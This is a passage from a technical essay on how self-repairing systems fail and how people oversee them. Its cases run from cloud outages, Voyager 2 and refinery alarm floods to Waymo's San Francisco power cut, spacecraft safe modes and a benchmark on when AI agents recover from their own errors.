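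The lists had been growing for months because customers had quickly adopted a new feature that let them search their tables in additional ways, and each additional index had its own partitions. For some servers, the metadata service now took almost as long to prepare the list as the time limit allowed. Nobody noticed, because AWS did not monitor the size of the lists closely enough.

At 2:19 a.m. on Sunday, 20 September, a brief network disruption cut off some of the storage servers. They all requested their lists at once, which slowed the metadata service so much that many requests exceeded the time limit. The servers whose requests timed out took themselves out of service and kept retrying. The extra load also delayed responses to servers that the disruption had not affected, so many of these also stopped serving customers. Some servers got their list, returned to service and dropped out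 again at the next check. By 2:37 a.m., about 55 per cent of customers' requests were failing.

Engineers tried to add capacity to the metadata service, but it was so overloaded that it could not process their commands either. At 5:06 a.m. they decided to pause the servers' requests to it. This reduced retries and let the engineers add capacity. By 7:10 a.m. error rates were low enough for most customers to work normally again.

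The self-removal rule makes sense for a single server with a bad connection, because others hold copies of its data. But the rule did not limit how many servers could remove themselves at once. Afterwards AWS added capacity, lengthened the time limit, had the servers send requests less often and monitored the size of the lists more strictly. It also planned to split the metadata service so that each part would serve only some of the storage servers.

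The outage also exposed a timeout that was too long. When customers tried to log in to AWS's control website, the login program waited tens of seconds for the answer to a request that depended on DynamoDB, though it did not need the answer. Engineers had shortened this timeout in a new version, which they were still testing when the outage began.

### Watchdog timers and Voyager 2

A watchdog timer detects a hung program inside a single machine. It counts down, and the program must keep resetting it. If the program hangs, the timer reaches zero and restarts the processor. The timer can miss a fault, because one part of a program may keep resetting it while another is stuck. If the timer is shorter than the program's longest task, it restarts a healthy program, which begins the same task and runs out of time again.

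A spacecraft's command-loss timer is similar, but it restarts whenever a command arrives from Earth. If it runs out, the spacecraft responds as if its receiver had failed and switches to the spare. The silence could also mean that a ground station has broken down or controllers have not sent anything.

In early April 1978, while Voyager 2 was on its way to Jupiter, controllers sent it no commands for about a week. Its watchdog timer ran out, and the spacecraft switched from its primary receiver to the backup, which had a fault that nobody knew about. *Voyager mission telecommunication firsts* describes the fault as a shorted capacitor in the part of the receiver that locks on to the signal from Earth. The receiver could lock on only within a very narrow range of frequencies, which drifted as the spacecraft's temperature changed, so commands sent in the usual way did not get through.

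The spacecraft's automatic routine later switched back to the primary receiver, which soon failed permanently. NASA's *Receiver 1 Power Converter Failure on Voyager 2 (1978)* (1996) attributes the failure to screws that were too long and pressed metal parts against a poorly insulated area. The controllers had to wait for the timer to run out again, which switched the spacecraft to the damaged backup. They then regained full command by working out which frequency the backup could receive at a given moment and transmitting on it.

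The timer's first switch was a mistake, because the primary receiver still worked. The later switch to the backup saved the mission, since a spacecraft with a failed receiver cannot pick up a command to switch to another. A longer timer might have prevented the first switch, but it would have delayed the later one. Controllers can keep such timers from running out by accident by sending commands that only reset them, as Voyager's controllers were still doing in 2009.

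The project also prepared for losing the second receiver. According to *Backup mission load*, an entry on a space history site, engineers stored a reduced programme of observations on board after the 1978 failure and later replaced it with one that covered Saturn and Uranus. If commands stopped arriving, Voyager 2 would make these observations and send the results to Earth. The *Voyager 30 Year Plan* includes a similar sequence for the journey beyond the planets.

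### When to interrupt an AI agent

Like a server that has stopped responding, an AI agent that has made a mistake may recover without intervention from people or monitoring software. To study how often this happens, *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) introduced ReInBench, a collection of records from 1,259 runs in which agents worked with websites, documents and spreadsheets. In one run, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake one step later and reopened the airline's website three steps after that.

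Two language models independently marked the errors in each record, and three researchers checked every mark. The researchers could see the models' answers, which may have influenced them. An error counted as recovered if the record showed that the agent had removed it or found a way around it without outside help. Of the 1,403 errors, 725 (52 per cent) met this test.

The last column of the table, which follows from the study's counts, shows how many errors the agents left uncorrected.

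| Model | Kind of task | Runs | Errors | Recovered | Unrecovered errors per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop and browser | 304 | 588 | 46% | 105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop and browser | 339 | 343 | 66% | 35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop and browser | 343 | 271 | 61% | 31 |
| GPT-5 | Web | 273 | 201 | 33% | 49 |

Kimi K2.5 recovered from a smaller share of its errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but left slightly fewer errors uncorrected because it made fewer. The GPT-5 figures are not comparable with the others because that agent did different tasks with different software, and its records contained no screenshots, which made recovery harder to confirm. Three of the four models date from 2025, and the newer Claude model did much better than the older one, so today's agents probably recover more often than these figures suggest.

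The median recovery took two steps on desktop and browser tasks and three on web tasks, although the slowest took 78 and 48 steps respectively. Agents usually noticed an error within about a step, but the time they took to correct it varied more.

Runs succeeded 60 per cent of the time when the agent recovered from every error. When it recovered from only some errors, the success rate was 18 per cent, about the same as the 21 per cent for runs with no recovery. Duan and colleagues also found that after recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76 per cent of later errors of the same type, compared with 48 per cent of errors of other types. They suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. But errors of the type already corrected may simply be easier to correct, and the results are consistent with both explanations.

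Duan and colleagues then tried to predict, when an error occurred, whether the agent would recover. Their method, ReCoF, combines patterns learned from earlier runs with a language model's assessment of the current error. They tested it on 238 errors from the three desktop and browser agents. It was right about 75 per cent of the time, and the results imply that always predicting recovery would have been right about 60 per cent. ReCoF missed about three in ten of the errors that agents did not correct, and about three in ten of its warnings were false. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was barely more accurate than simply asking a language model.

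A supervisor could also give an agent two or three steps to correct an error before intervening, much as a failure detector waits for a late heartbeat. On desktop and browser tasks, agents recovered from 55 per cent of errors, and at least half of those recoveries took no more than two steps. So if an error is still there after two steps, the chance that the agent will ever correct it falls to 38 per cent or less.

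Whether that is wise depends on what the agent can do in those steps. Two more clicks in a spreadsheet do little harm if someone can undo them, but two more clicks on a payment page may not be reversible. ReInBench does not measure how much harm each error caused. Duan and colleagues also did not intervene, so their results show when an agent is likely to need help, but not whether help would have worked.

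## False confidence, alerts and the handover to people

People can step in only if they know that a system has a problem. Self-repair makes problems harder to notice, because each successful repair removes the symptoms that would have alerted someone.

### How repair hides the loss of spares

Suppose the online shop keeps its orders on four disks, each with a complete copy. The shop can run on any one disk, and when a disk fails, the software switches to another within a second. Each working disk has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any week, independently of the others, and nobody replaces failed disks.

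| Failed disks | What customers see | Health check | Faults left before the shop loses its orders | Chance of losing them in the next week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Normal service | Passes | 4 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 | Normal service | Passes | 3 | 1 in a million |
| 2 | Normal service | Passes | 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | Normal service | Passes | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 4 | Nothing works | Fails | 0 | Already lost |

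The risk grows a millionfold over the first four rows, but customers notice no difference and the health check shows none. On average, the first disk fails after 25 weeks, the second 33 weeks later, the third after another 50 and the last after another 100. The shop therefore runs for about four years without an outage and spends almost half of that time on its last disk. After three years of perfect service, a manager might well decide to spend less on maintenance.

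If someone replaces each failed disk within a week on average, the same four disks would in theory last more than 80,000 years. A fire or a bad batch of disks would cause a failure much sooner, but the improvement is still enormous. The failover software is the same in both cases, and the only difference is that someone finds out about the broken disk and replaces it.

Retries hide problems in a similar way. If the share of attempts that fail at random rises from 1 to 10 per cent, a request with three attempts still fails only one time in a thousand, and few customers will complain. Someone who counts retries can see the tenfold increase long before many customers notice a problem.

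Automatic control of a physical process can also conceal a growing fault. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that a controller can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects until the trend is beyond control. Imagine a tank that supplies a factory with 40 litres of water a minute through a pipe that starts to leak. The leak grows by 10 litres a minute every hour, and a controller keeps the water level constant by opening the inlet valve further. The valve can deliver at most 100 litres a minute, so the level gauge shows nothing unusual for six hours, and then the tank begins to empty. The position of the valve would have revealed the leak in the first hour.

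Bainbridge therefore wanted controllers to monitor unusual movements in the variables as well as the result. She also argued that automatic systems "should fail obviously", and warned against designing them to degrade gradually, as people can. The shop's software can make the loss of a disk obvious to the people who can replace it while keeping the shop open. Stopping the service at the first fault would make the spares pointless.

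### Gray failure

In the disk example, the software at least registers each fault. In a gray failure, the system's own monitor finds it healthy while at least one program that uses it finds it unhealthy. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) developed this definition from incidents at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. (The lead author is not the Huang of the metastable-failure survey.)

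| | Monitor finds no problem | Monitor finds a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Users find no problem | Healthy, or a fault without visible effects | Early warning or false alarm |
| Users find a problem | Gray failure | Ordinary failure, which triggers a repair |

Many faults pass through three of these cells. A program with a memory leak works normally at first, then slows down for its users while it still answers health checks, and finally crashes. The monitor detects the crash, but by then it is too late for an early, easy repair.

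In one type of incident at Azure, virtual servers lost most of their network connection, for example because of a faulty driver. The repair program relied on heartbeats, which a helper on the same physical machine collected locally and forwarded over its own working connection. The heartbeats still arrived on time, so the program took no action until a customer complained.

A storage incident did more damage. One data server was nearly full, but because of a bug, its reports to the storage manager didn't show this. The manager kept sending it new data, and the server crashed and restarted. Restarting didn't free any space, so the server kept crashing until a failure detector classified it as beyond repair and removed it. With less storage overall, the remaining servers filled up and went through the same cycle until the service collapsed.

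Gray failure can even turn extra spares into a disadvantage. In a data centre network, traffic can take any of several central switches. If one switch stops completely, the network routes around it. If it silently drops some of the data passing through it, the network keeps using it. To answer one customer's request, a server may have to contact many others and wait for nearly all of them. If there are n central switches and the server sends out m messages, the chance that at least one message passes through a particular switch is

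1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m

If a request sends 100 messages, each through one of 16 switches chosen at random, the chance that at least one message crosses a particular switch is 99.8 per cent, so one bad switch can delay almost every request. If each switch independently spends 1 per cent of its time dropping data unnoticed, at least one is doing so about 4 per cent of the time in a network with four switches, and about 15 per cent of the time in one with 16.

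Huang and colleagues say that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents. This is an informed judgement based on their own experience, and they give no count. Li and Huang (2024) repeated the diagnosis seven years later in a talk also titled *Gray Failure*, but this is not independent confirmation, because one of them works at Azure and the other led the original paper.

The obvious remedy is to test what users need. For the shop, the health checker could look up a product, put it in a basket and start a purchase instead of only checking whether server A responds. Such a check finds more faults, but it can also point to the wrong part. If the shared database fails, the test purchase fails on both servers, and a checker that follows the first row of its table will replace two healthy machines. The Azure team had a related problem when storage or network faults crashed virtual servers and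 the monitoring identified the servers as the cause. They found it useful to combine reports from many machines and compare them with a map of the network, because a fault that looks random on one server may form a pattern across a thousand. They also warn that too many test requests can overload a system that is already in difficulty.

### What automation leaves for people to do

When monitoring and repair both fall short, the last resort is usually a human operator. Bainbridge argues that automation makes the operator's job harder, because designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator to do the rest, watch the machine and take over when it fails.

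Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a chemical plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, whereas a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After a long time watching an automatic controller do the work, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. The operator also takes over at a difficult moment, because something must have gone wrong with the process or the controller.

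Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge reported that people who controlled plants by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was happening. In an emergency, an operator who has only been watching for alarms has to act before forming this picture.

According to the vigilance studies Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Having the operator write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. If a computer makes decisions because it is faster and can process more data than a person, a person cannot check each decision in time.

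She recommended regular periods of manual control and practice on simulators. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she also wanted operators to learn general strategies for solving problems as well as responses to specific faults. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response would work. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need operators to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. That training is easy to cut from a budget because the system's good record makes it look unnecessary.

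Much of this was reasoning supported by scattered studies. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a 2012 review, looked at case studies from three fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. More recently, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) measured a possible loss of skill among doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system to point out growths in the bowel. The study compared examinations done without the AI before and after its introduction. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the drop.

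### Experiments on complacency

Psychologists use the term automation complacency when people monitor an automated system less carefully than they should. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer and manage fuel by hand in a simplified flight simulator while a program monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. When the program missed a fault, the volunteers were supposed to correct it themselves. They caught 82 per cent of the missed faults in groups where the program's reliability alternated between high and low, but only 33 per cent in groups where it was constant. The effect disappeared when monitoring the program was their only task.

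Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research that followed in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that people become complacent when they have several tasks and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. This happens to experts too, and simple practice does not prevent it. The review also covers automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong advice or overlooking a problem because the machine did not point it out. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both effects largely to attention, so they are difficult to avoid in an emergency, when operators have the most to do.

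Studies of AI advice also show large effects. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. The researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main test wrong. Doctors in a clinic would probably learn to distrust a tool that failed so often, so the experiment shows how strongly a suggestion can influence them rather than how often this harms patients.

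*Attention and complacency* (Moray and Inagaki, 2000) argues that operators who rarely check a machine are complacent only if they check it less often than would be best. An operator with five jobs should check the most reliable machine least often. An operator who does this will sometimes miss a failure, even though the time was better spent elsewhere.

The size of the harm also depends on the comparison. Suppose a person working alone catches 80 per cent of faults and a program catches 95 per cent. If the person independently caught 80 per cent of the faults the program missed, the two together would miss 1 per cent of all faults. If the person caught only a third of them, as in the constant-reliability groups, the two would miss about 3.3 per cent. Complacency would then more than triple the number of missed faults, but the two would still miss far fewer than the 20 per cent the person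 would miss alone.

Some older findings that Bainbridge cites also favour automation. In one cockpit simulator study, pilots performed better overall with an autopilot when the situation was complex. In another, pilots planned more during aircraft emergencies with the autopilot on, apparently because it left them time to think. In a third, people let the computer make most of the decisions when their workload was light and overrode it much more often when their workload was heavy, which one would not expect of complacent operators.

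Researchers also disagree about whether more automation makes the eventual failure worse. According to a NASA presentation on automation failure, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails, and showing people what the machine is doing reduces the problems. However, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports no such trade-off among trained nuclear operators in a realistic simulator. Professional crews who train for failures may therefore do better than volunteers in a laboratory, but keeping them in practice remains a problem.

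### What an alert should contain

If people cannot keep watching, the system has to call them. A message that disk 3 has failed and the software has switched to disk 4 is accurate but does not give an engineer much reason to get out of bed. The same event looks different in an alert with four pieces of information:

| Information | Example for the shop |
|---|---|
| Spares remaining | One of four disks still works |
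| Repairs attempted | Three failovers succeeded; two attempts to copy the data to a new disk failed for lack of space |
| Time left | A 1 in 100 chance of losing all orders each week; a new copy takes six hours |
| Decision needed | Free up space now, or close the shop until the copy is complete |

Repairs can hide how few spares are left, so reporting the number lets the engineer see it. The list of attempted repairs keeps the engineer from repeating them and may point to the cause. If a repair succeeds but has to run again an hour later, it probably cleared an error without removing the fault. The two items also give the engineer some of the information that an operator in continuous control would already have.

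The time left before a failure determines whether the engineer can wait until morning. That time is easy to calculate when the trend is steady. A server with 6,000 megabytes of free memory that loses 50 a minute will run out in two hours. The estimate is much less reliable when one failure speeds up the next. On the Iberian grid, the voltage had been rising for minutes before relays disconnected one plant after another within seconds.

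The hardest part of designing an alert is naming the decision the operator must make. After the Milford Haven refinery explosion, IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, included among its lessons that companies should write down the operator's response to each alarm. Doing so is a good test of whether an alarm is worth having, because one that requires no response only takes up attention. But nobody can write down the response to a failure that nobody foresaw, which is when an operator is most needed. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. In these cases, an alert can at least list which prepared responses have failed and what the operator can still switch off safely.

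### Milford Haven and alarm floods

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires hit the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A lightning strike that morning had started a fire and disrupted the plant, but operators kept one large unit running. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. The excess escaped through the pressure relief system into a drum on the line to the flare, where refineries burn off unwanted gas. The drum overfilled and its outlet pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded around five hours after the lightning strike.

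The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated the accident. Its case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists poor maintenance, a plant change whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The control room screens gave no overview of the process, and too many alarms made the operators' response less effective.

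According to the full investigation report of 1997, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they split the alarms evenly, each had less than five seconds per alarm. Some of the alarms were useful, but the operators had no time to find them among the rest.

Industrial guidance now sets limits on how many alarms one operator should receive. EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of industrial equipment users, rates an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation as very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. After a major disturbance, fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes should be manageable, but more than 100 are definitely excessive. An American standard, ISA-18.2, defines an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for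 one operator. At Milford Haven, each operator received about 125 in ten minutes.

If it takes one minute to read, understand and respond to an alarm, ten alarms fill the ten minutes. This leaves no time to work out what the alarms have in common, which matters most in a compound failure. The Qantas crew over Indonesia faced a similar flow of warnings after their engine burst, but their aircraft could still fly and they had time to work through the warnings.

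Engineers can reduce a flood of alarms by grouping those that share a cause or suppressing those that follow automatically from another. If the shop's database fails, for example, the engineer doesn't need 40 further messages about programs that depend on it. But grouping relies on a model of which faults cause which symptoms, so it has the same weakness as a contingency plan. If one of the 40 programs has a separate fault, the software may suppress the only sign of it. Bainbridge called for "alarms on alarms" and some form of automatic alarm analysis, but also warned that a proliferation of flashing lights would confuse people. Better design can ease this conflict but can't remove it, because a designer who cuts alarms has to decide in advance which information will be unimportant.

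### The San Francisco power cut

Too many alarms can overload one person's attention. A control centre can also fail if too many requests arrive at once, even when each one is clear and easy to answer.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in the city, explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a junction where every driver must stop before proceeding. When a car is uncertain, it may ask a remote employee to confirm that it can go, and then it waits for an answer. Waymo had introduced these confirmations out of caution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

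In a filing to the state's public utilities commission, Waymo (2026) described how the arrangement broke down:

- From about noon, the first traffic lights failed. The cars crossed these junctions without notable problems for several hours.
- At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number and answers took longer. Some cars stood still at dark junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion.
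- At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its taxi service and began to park its cars or send them back to their depots.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, but also stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes, unable to proceed without help. Not all of these stops happened at dark junctions, and some had other causes, such as heavy traffic. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the others.

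SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports from a March 2026 city hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. This is almost certainly the number of stops rather than cars, since only 829 cars were in the area. Waymo says it can't speculate about the experience of emergency services, but SFCTA reports that at least three cars got in the way of emergency crews. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation itself.

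The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency workers. The city's dispatchers called it 31 times, and in one case emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The power cut therefore overwhelmed the normal channel for help and the backup channel at once, which was a common-cause failure in the organisation rather than the machines.

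Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent software failure in the cars. Each car did what its designers intended. However, having every car ask and wait was also a design decision, so the distinction between operational and software failure should not count in the software's favour.

### Why staffing for independent requests breaks down

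Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The agents answer specific questions from the cars, and the car's software can reject their advice. They do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. Waymo has not published how often cars ask or how long an answer takes, so the following numbers are invented.

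Suppose each car sends one help request an hour and an agent takes half a minute to answer it. The 3,000 cars then send 50 requests a minute, which keep 50 × 0.5 = 25 agents busy on average. If the requests are independent, the number of busy agents has a standard deviation of √25 = 5. Forty agents, three standard deviations above the average, would almost always be enough, and 70 would seem far more than necessary.

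A larger fleet seems to need even fewer agents per car. With 12,000 cars, the average rises fourfold to 100 busy agents, but the standard deviation only doubles to 10. The company can therefore manage with 130 agents, about one for every 92 cars instead of one for every 75. This saving arises because the cars need help independently of one another, so when one car in Phoenix needs help, most others do not.

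In a power cut, hundreds of cars need help for the same reason. Suppose 800 cars are in the affected area, and each drives for two minutes before reaching another junction where it needs help. If agents responded at once, each car would spend half a minute of every two and a half with an agent, so these cars alone would keep 160 agents busy. Seventy agents can give at most 140 answers a minute, so each car gets one only every 800/140 = 5.7 minutes. It drives for two of those minutes and waits for the other 3.7.

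The table compares possible remedies. It assumes that all the agents help only the cars in the dark area, which is generous.

| Situation | Agents | Driving time between requests | Time until the car can go | Cars standing still at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 70 | 60 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 7 |
| Power cut | 70 | 2 minutes | 3.7 minutes | 520 |
| Power cut, twice the staff | 140 | 2 minutes | 0.9 minutes | 240 |
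| Power cut, a fifth of the requests | 70 | 10 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 38 |

Doubling the staff helps, but the company would have to pay 70 extra people on every ordinary evening, when fewer than seven agents could handle all the requests from these cars. Cutting the number of requests works better, and it costs less if the cars can cross the junctions safely without an agent's help.

Real traffic would make the second row worse, because stationary cars block others. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) notes that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as a separate case. An agent who answers the longest-waiting car first may be giving permission to a car that is still blocked.

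Daw, Hampshire and Pender had studied this staffing problem in *Beyond Safety Drivers* (2019), which analyses remote support centres where tasks arrive in large batches. They had in mind a car that, as it approaches an uncertain situation, sends several simulated versions of it to many people at once. In their analysis, the number of staff needed grows in proportion to the size of the batches, so a centre loses the savings it would get if requests arrived independently. They still found remote support far more efficient than a safety driver in every car, and they noted that disasters also produce large batches. In San Francisco, the batch came from hundreds of cars, each sending one simple question.

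Waymo has since made two changes. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces how many requests they send. Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. On 20 December, such an alert could have come at about 5 p.m. and saved most of the 55 minutes before Waymo suspended the service. With the first change, staff could have marked the region soon after the first lights failed at noon, while the agents were still answering promptly.

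## Safe modes and how they fail

A driverless taxi is in a simple safe mode when it stops at a junction where the traffic lights are out and waits for an employee's answer. This works well for one car on an empty street, but in San Francisco the waiting cars blocked traffic. So whether a safe mode is safe depends on what the system needs while it waits and what happens around it.

### What makes a state safe

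Morgan (2011), in *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight*, gives four conditions for a spacecraft:

- It produces more power than it uses. Otherwise the battery sets a deadline for the repair.
- Its temperature is stable. If the fuel freezes, for example, the spacecraft can no longer turn its antenna towards the Earth.
- It can communicate with the ground.
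- Its configuration is known and predictable, so that engineers can tell the effects of the fault from the effects of the response.

The first three require the spacecraft to point in the right direction, and the equipment that points it is a common source of failures. *On Attitude Recovery of Spacecraft using Nonlinear Control* (2020) reports an analysis of about 150 spacecraft failures over 25 years, in which attitude and orbit control accounted for about a third.

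When the needs conflict, NASA's guideline puts protecting the hardware first, receiving commands second and sending data third. Receiving comes before sending because controllers can help a spacecraft only if it can receive their commands. If it has stopped transmitting, for example, they may still be able to command it to switch on its transmitter.

The guideline also requires that entering safe mode by mistake must not endanger the spacecraft. If that holds, designers can make the triggers sensitive, because a false alarm only wastes time. Voyager 2's watchdog timer did not meet this standard in 1978, when a false alarm switched the spacecraft to a defective receiver.

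### How Cassini entered safe mode

Cassini, which studied Saturn, had three generators that turned the heat of radioactive decay into electricity. Morgan describes what its software would do if one of them short-circuited:

1. Trigger: a monitor finds that the power has dropped below a threshold. The drop must last for a set time, so that a brief dip does not start the response.
2. Load shedding: the power system isolates all three generators, switches off everything non-essential, restores the voltage and switches the essential equipment back on, including the main computer.
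3. Diagnosis: the main computer checks the generators and reconnects those that work.
4. Pointing: the computer cancels the stored commands and turns the main antenna towards the Sun. A solar-powered spacecraft would point its panels there. Seen from Saturn, the Earth is never more than about six degrees from the Sun, so Cassini's antenna also points roughly towards home.
5. Waiting: the spacecraft communicates at a low data rate until engineers send commands. Under NASA's guideline, it must not restart the cancelled activities by itself.

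The power system has to act first because safe mode is a program, and the computer cannot run it without electricity.

At first, Cassini's safe mode sent only five bits a second, so a million bits of diagnostic data would have taken 2.3 days to send. The project had allowed two weeks for a recovery, which was reasonable on the long flight to Saturn. Once Cassini was orbiting Saturn, it needed three course corrections per orbit and could have drifted off course in two weeks. Engineers therefore added a response that raised the rate to 1,896 bits a second one hour after safe mode began, so that a million bits took about nine minutes.

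Cassini also had a command-loss timer, set to several days. If it ran out, the spacecraft entered safe mode, waited 15 hours, then swapped radio equipment in stages five to seven hours apart. A signal took about three hours to travel to Earth and back, so controllers had time to try each new arrangement. After almost six days, Cassini switched to its other main computer and began again.

This search continued until a command arrived. According to Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, it is the only response that does not eventually disable itself. The others do so to prevent a false alarm from keeping them running forever.

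### Systems that cannot stop

Many factory robots can brake, switch off their motors and wait for a technician, and a spacecraft in cruise can usually coast. But an aircraft has to keep flying, and a spacecraft that shuts down its engine while braking into orbit will fly past the planet.

NASA's guideline ranks completing such an event above the safety of the spacecraft. Protecting the hardware would achieve little if the spacecraft missed its only chance to enter orbit. The rule that a false alarm must be harmless also becomes a goal rather than a requirement during the event. If a fault response has to interrupt a critical sequence, the sequence resumes as soon as the response ends.

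Safe mode can also endanger a mission during cruise. Electric engines produce so little thrust that they may have to run for weeks or months. *Statistical Analysis of the Role of Invariant Manifolds on Robust Trajectories* (2024) explains that safe mode switches the thrusters off, and the spacecraft may then lack the time or fuel to reach its target. Mission designers can check for this risk in advance by calculating how the spacecraft could recover from interruptions at different points along its route. *One Neural Operator for Re-planning Low-Thrust Cislunar Transfers after Thrust Outages* (2026) reports that engineers did this for Gateway, a planned station in lunar orbit, with three interruptions on each of 346 possible routes.

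Engineers distinguish two ways to design for a fault. A fail-silent component gives either a correct output or none. It can be built from two processors that do the same calculation and stop if their results differ. Comparing the results doesn't show which processor is wrong, but stopping keeps a wrong result from reaching the rest of the system. A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault. It might have three processors, so that two can outvote the third, or a second fail-silent pair that takes over when the first stops.

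Fail-silent parts can therefore form a fail-operational system, but only if one of them is still working. On Ariane 5, neither unit was working, and the active one was not silent because it still sent diagnostic data. A road vehicle falls between a robot and an aircraft because it must keep steering and braking after a failure, but only until it has pulled over.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, uses a simple backup to protect against design mistakes. An identical backup would share the same mistake, and a complicated alternative may have mistakes of its own. A complex controller normally runs the machine, the backup is a simple controller whose behaviour engineers can verify mathematically, and a switch transfers control between them. The simple controller may be slow or waste energy, as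 long as it keeps the machine safe.

The simple controller can keep the system safe only from certain states, which make up the recoverable region. Suppose a delivery cart is driving towards a wall at speed v, and the simple controller only brakes, at a rate a. The cart needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 4 metres per second, braking at 2 metres per second squared, that is 4 metres.

Switching exactly 4 metres from the wall would be risky, because the switch checks the cart only at intervals of T seconds. In between, the complex controller might accelerate at the highest rate the motor allows, A. By the next check, the cart could have travelled vT + ½AT² and reached a speed of v + AT. The complex controller may therefore stay in charge only if the distance d to the wall satisfies

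d ≥ vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)²/(2a)

With A = 1 metre per second squared, the simple controller has to take over at about 4.6 metres if checks happen every tenth of a second, and at 10.75 metres if they happen once a second. In general, every state the machine could reach before the next check, whatever the complex controller does, must lie within the recoverable region.

Nobody has to verify the complex controller, so it can be a neural network. But the guarantee still depends on correct measurements and a correct model of the machine. If a wet floor halves the braking rate, the cart needs 8 metres to stop from 4 metres a second, and switching to the simple controller at 4.6 metres is too late. A cautious designer can assume weak brakes, but then the simple controller will often take over when there is no danger.

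Learned controllers still need such a backup. *One Neural Operator for Re-planning Low-Thrust Cislunar Transfers after Thrust Outages* cites a neural network that steers a spacecraft after an engine interruption and recovers from more than 75 per cent of these events, which may leave up to a quarter for something else to handle. The 2026 paper's own network plans a new route and predicts whether the spacecraft can still arrive on time. This prediction resembles a learned map of the recoverable region. It could warn controllers early, but a Simplex switch would need a verified boundary.

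### Lewis

Like the Simplex architecture, a spacecraft's safe mode hands control to a simpler controller. On Lewis, a small NASA satellite for observing the Earth, that simpler controller failed. Lewis reached orbit on 23 August 1997, and ground controllers lost contact with it three days later. The Lewis Spacecraft Mission Failure Investigation Board (1998) named a "technically flawed" safe mode as the direct cause. It found that the flaw led to the loss of the satellite because ground controllers relied on the safe mode and did not watch the satellite closely enough.

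The safe mode was supposed to keep the solar panels facing the Sun for at least 72 hours without help from the ground. It pointed the satellite with thrusters and measured rotation with a single gyroscope, which covered two axes. The designers thought it unnecessary to measure rotation about the third axis, which pointed at the Sun, because turning about it does not change how much light the panels receive. They also believed that using several gyroscopes would make safe mode vulnerable if one of them failed.

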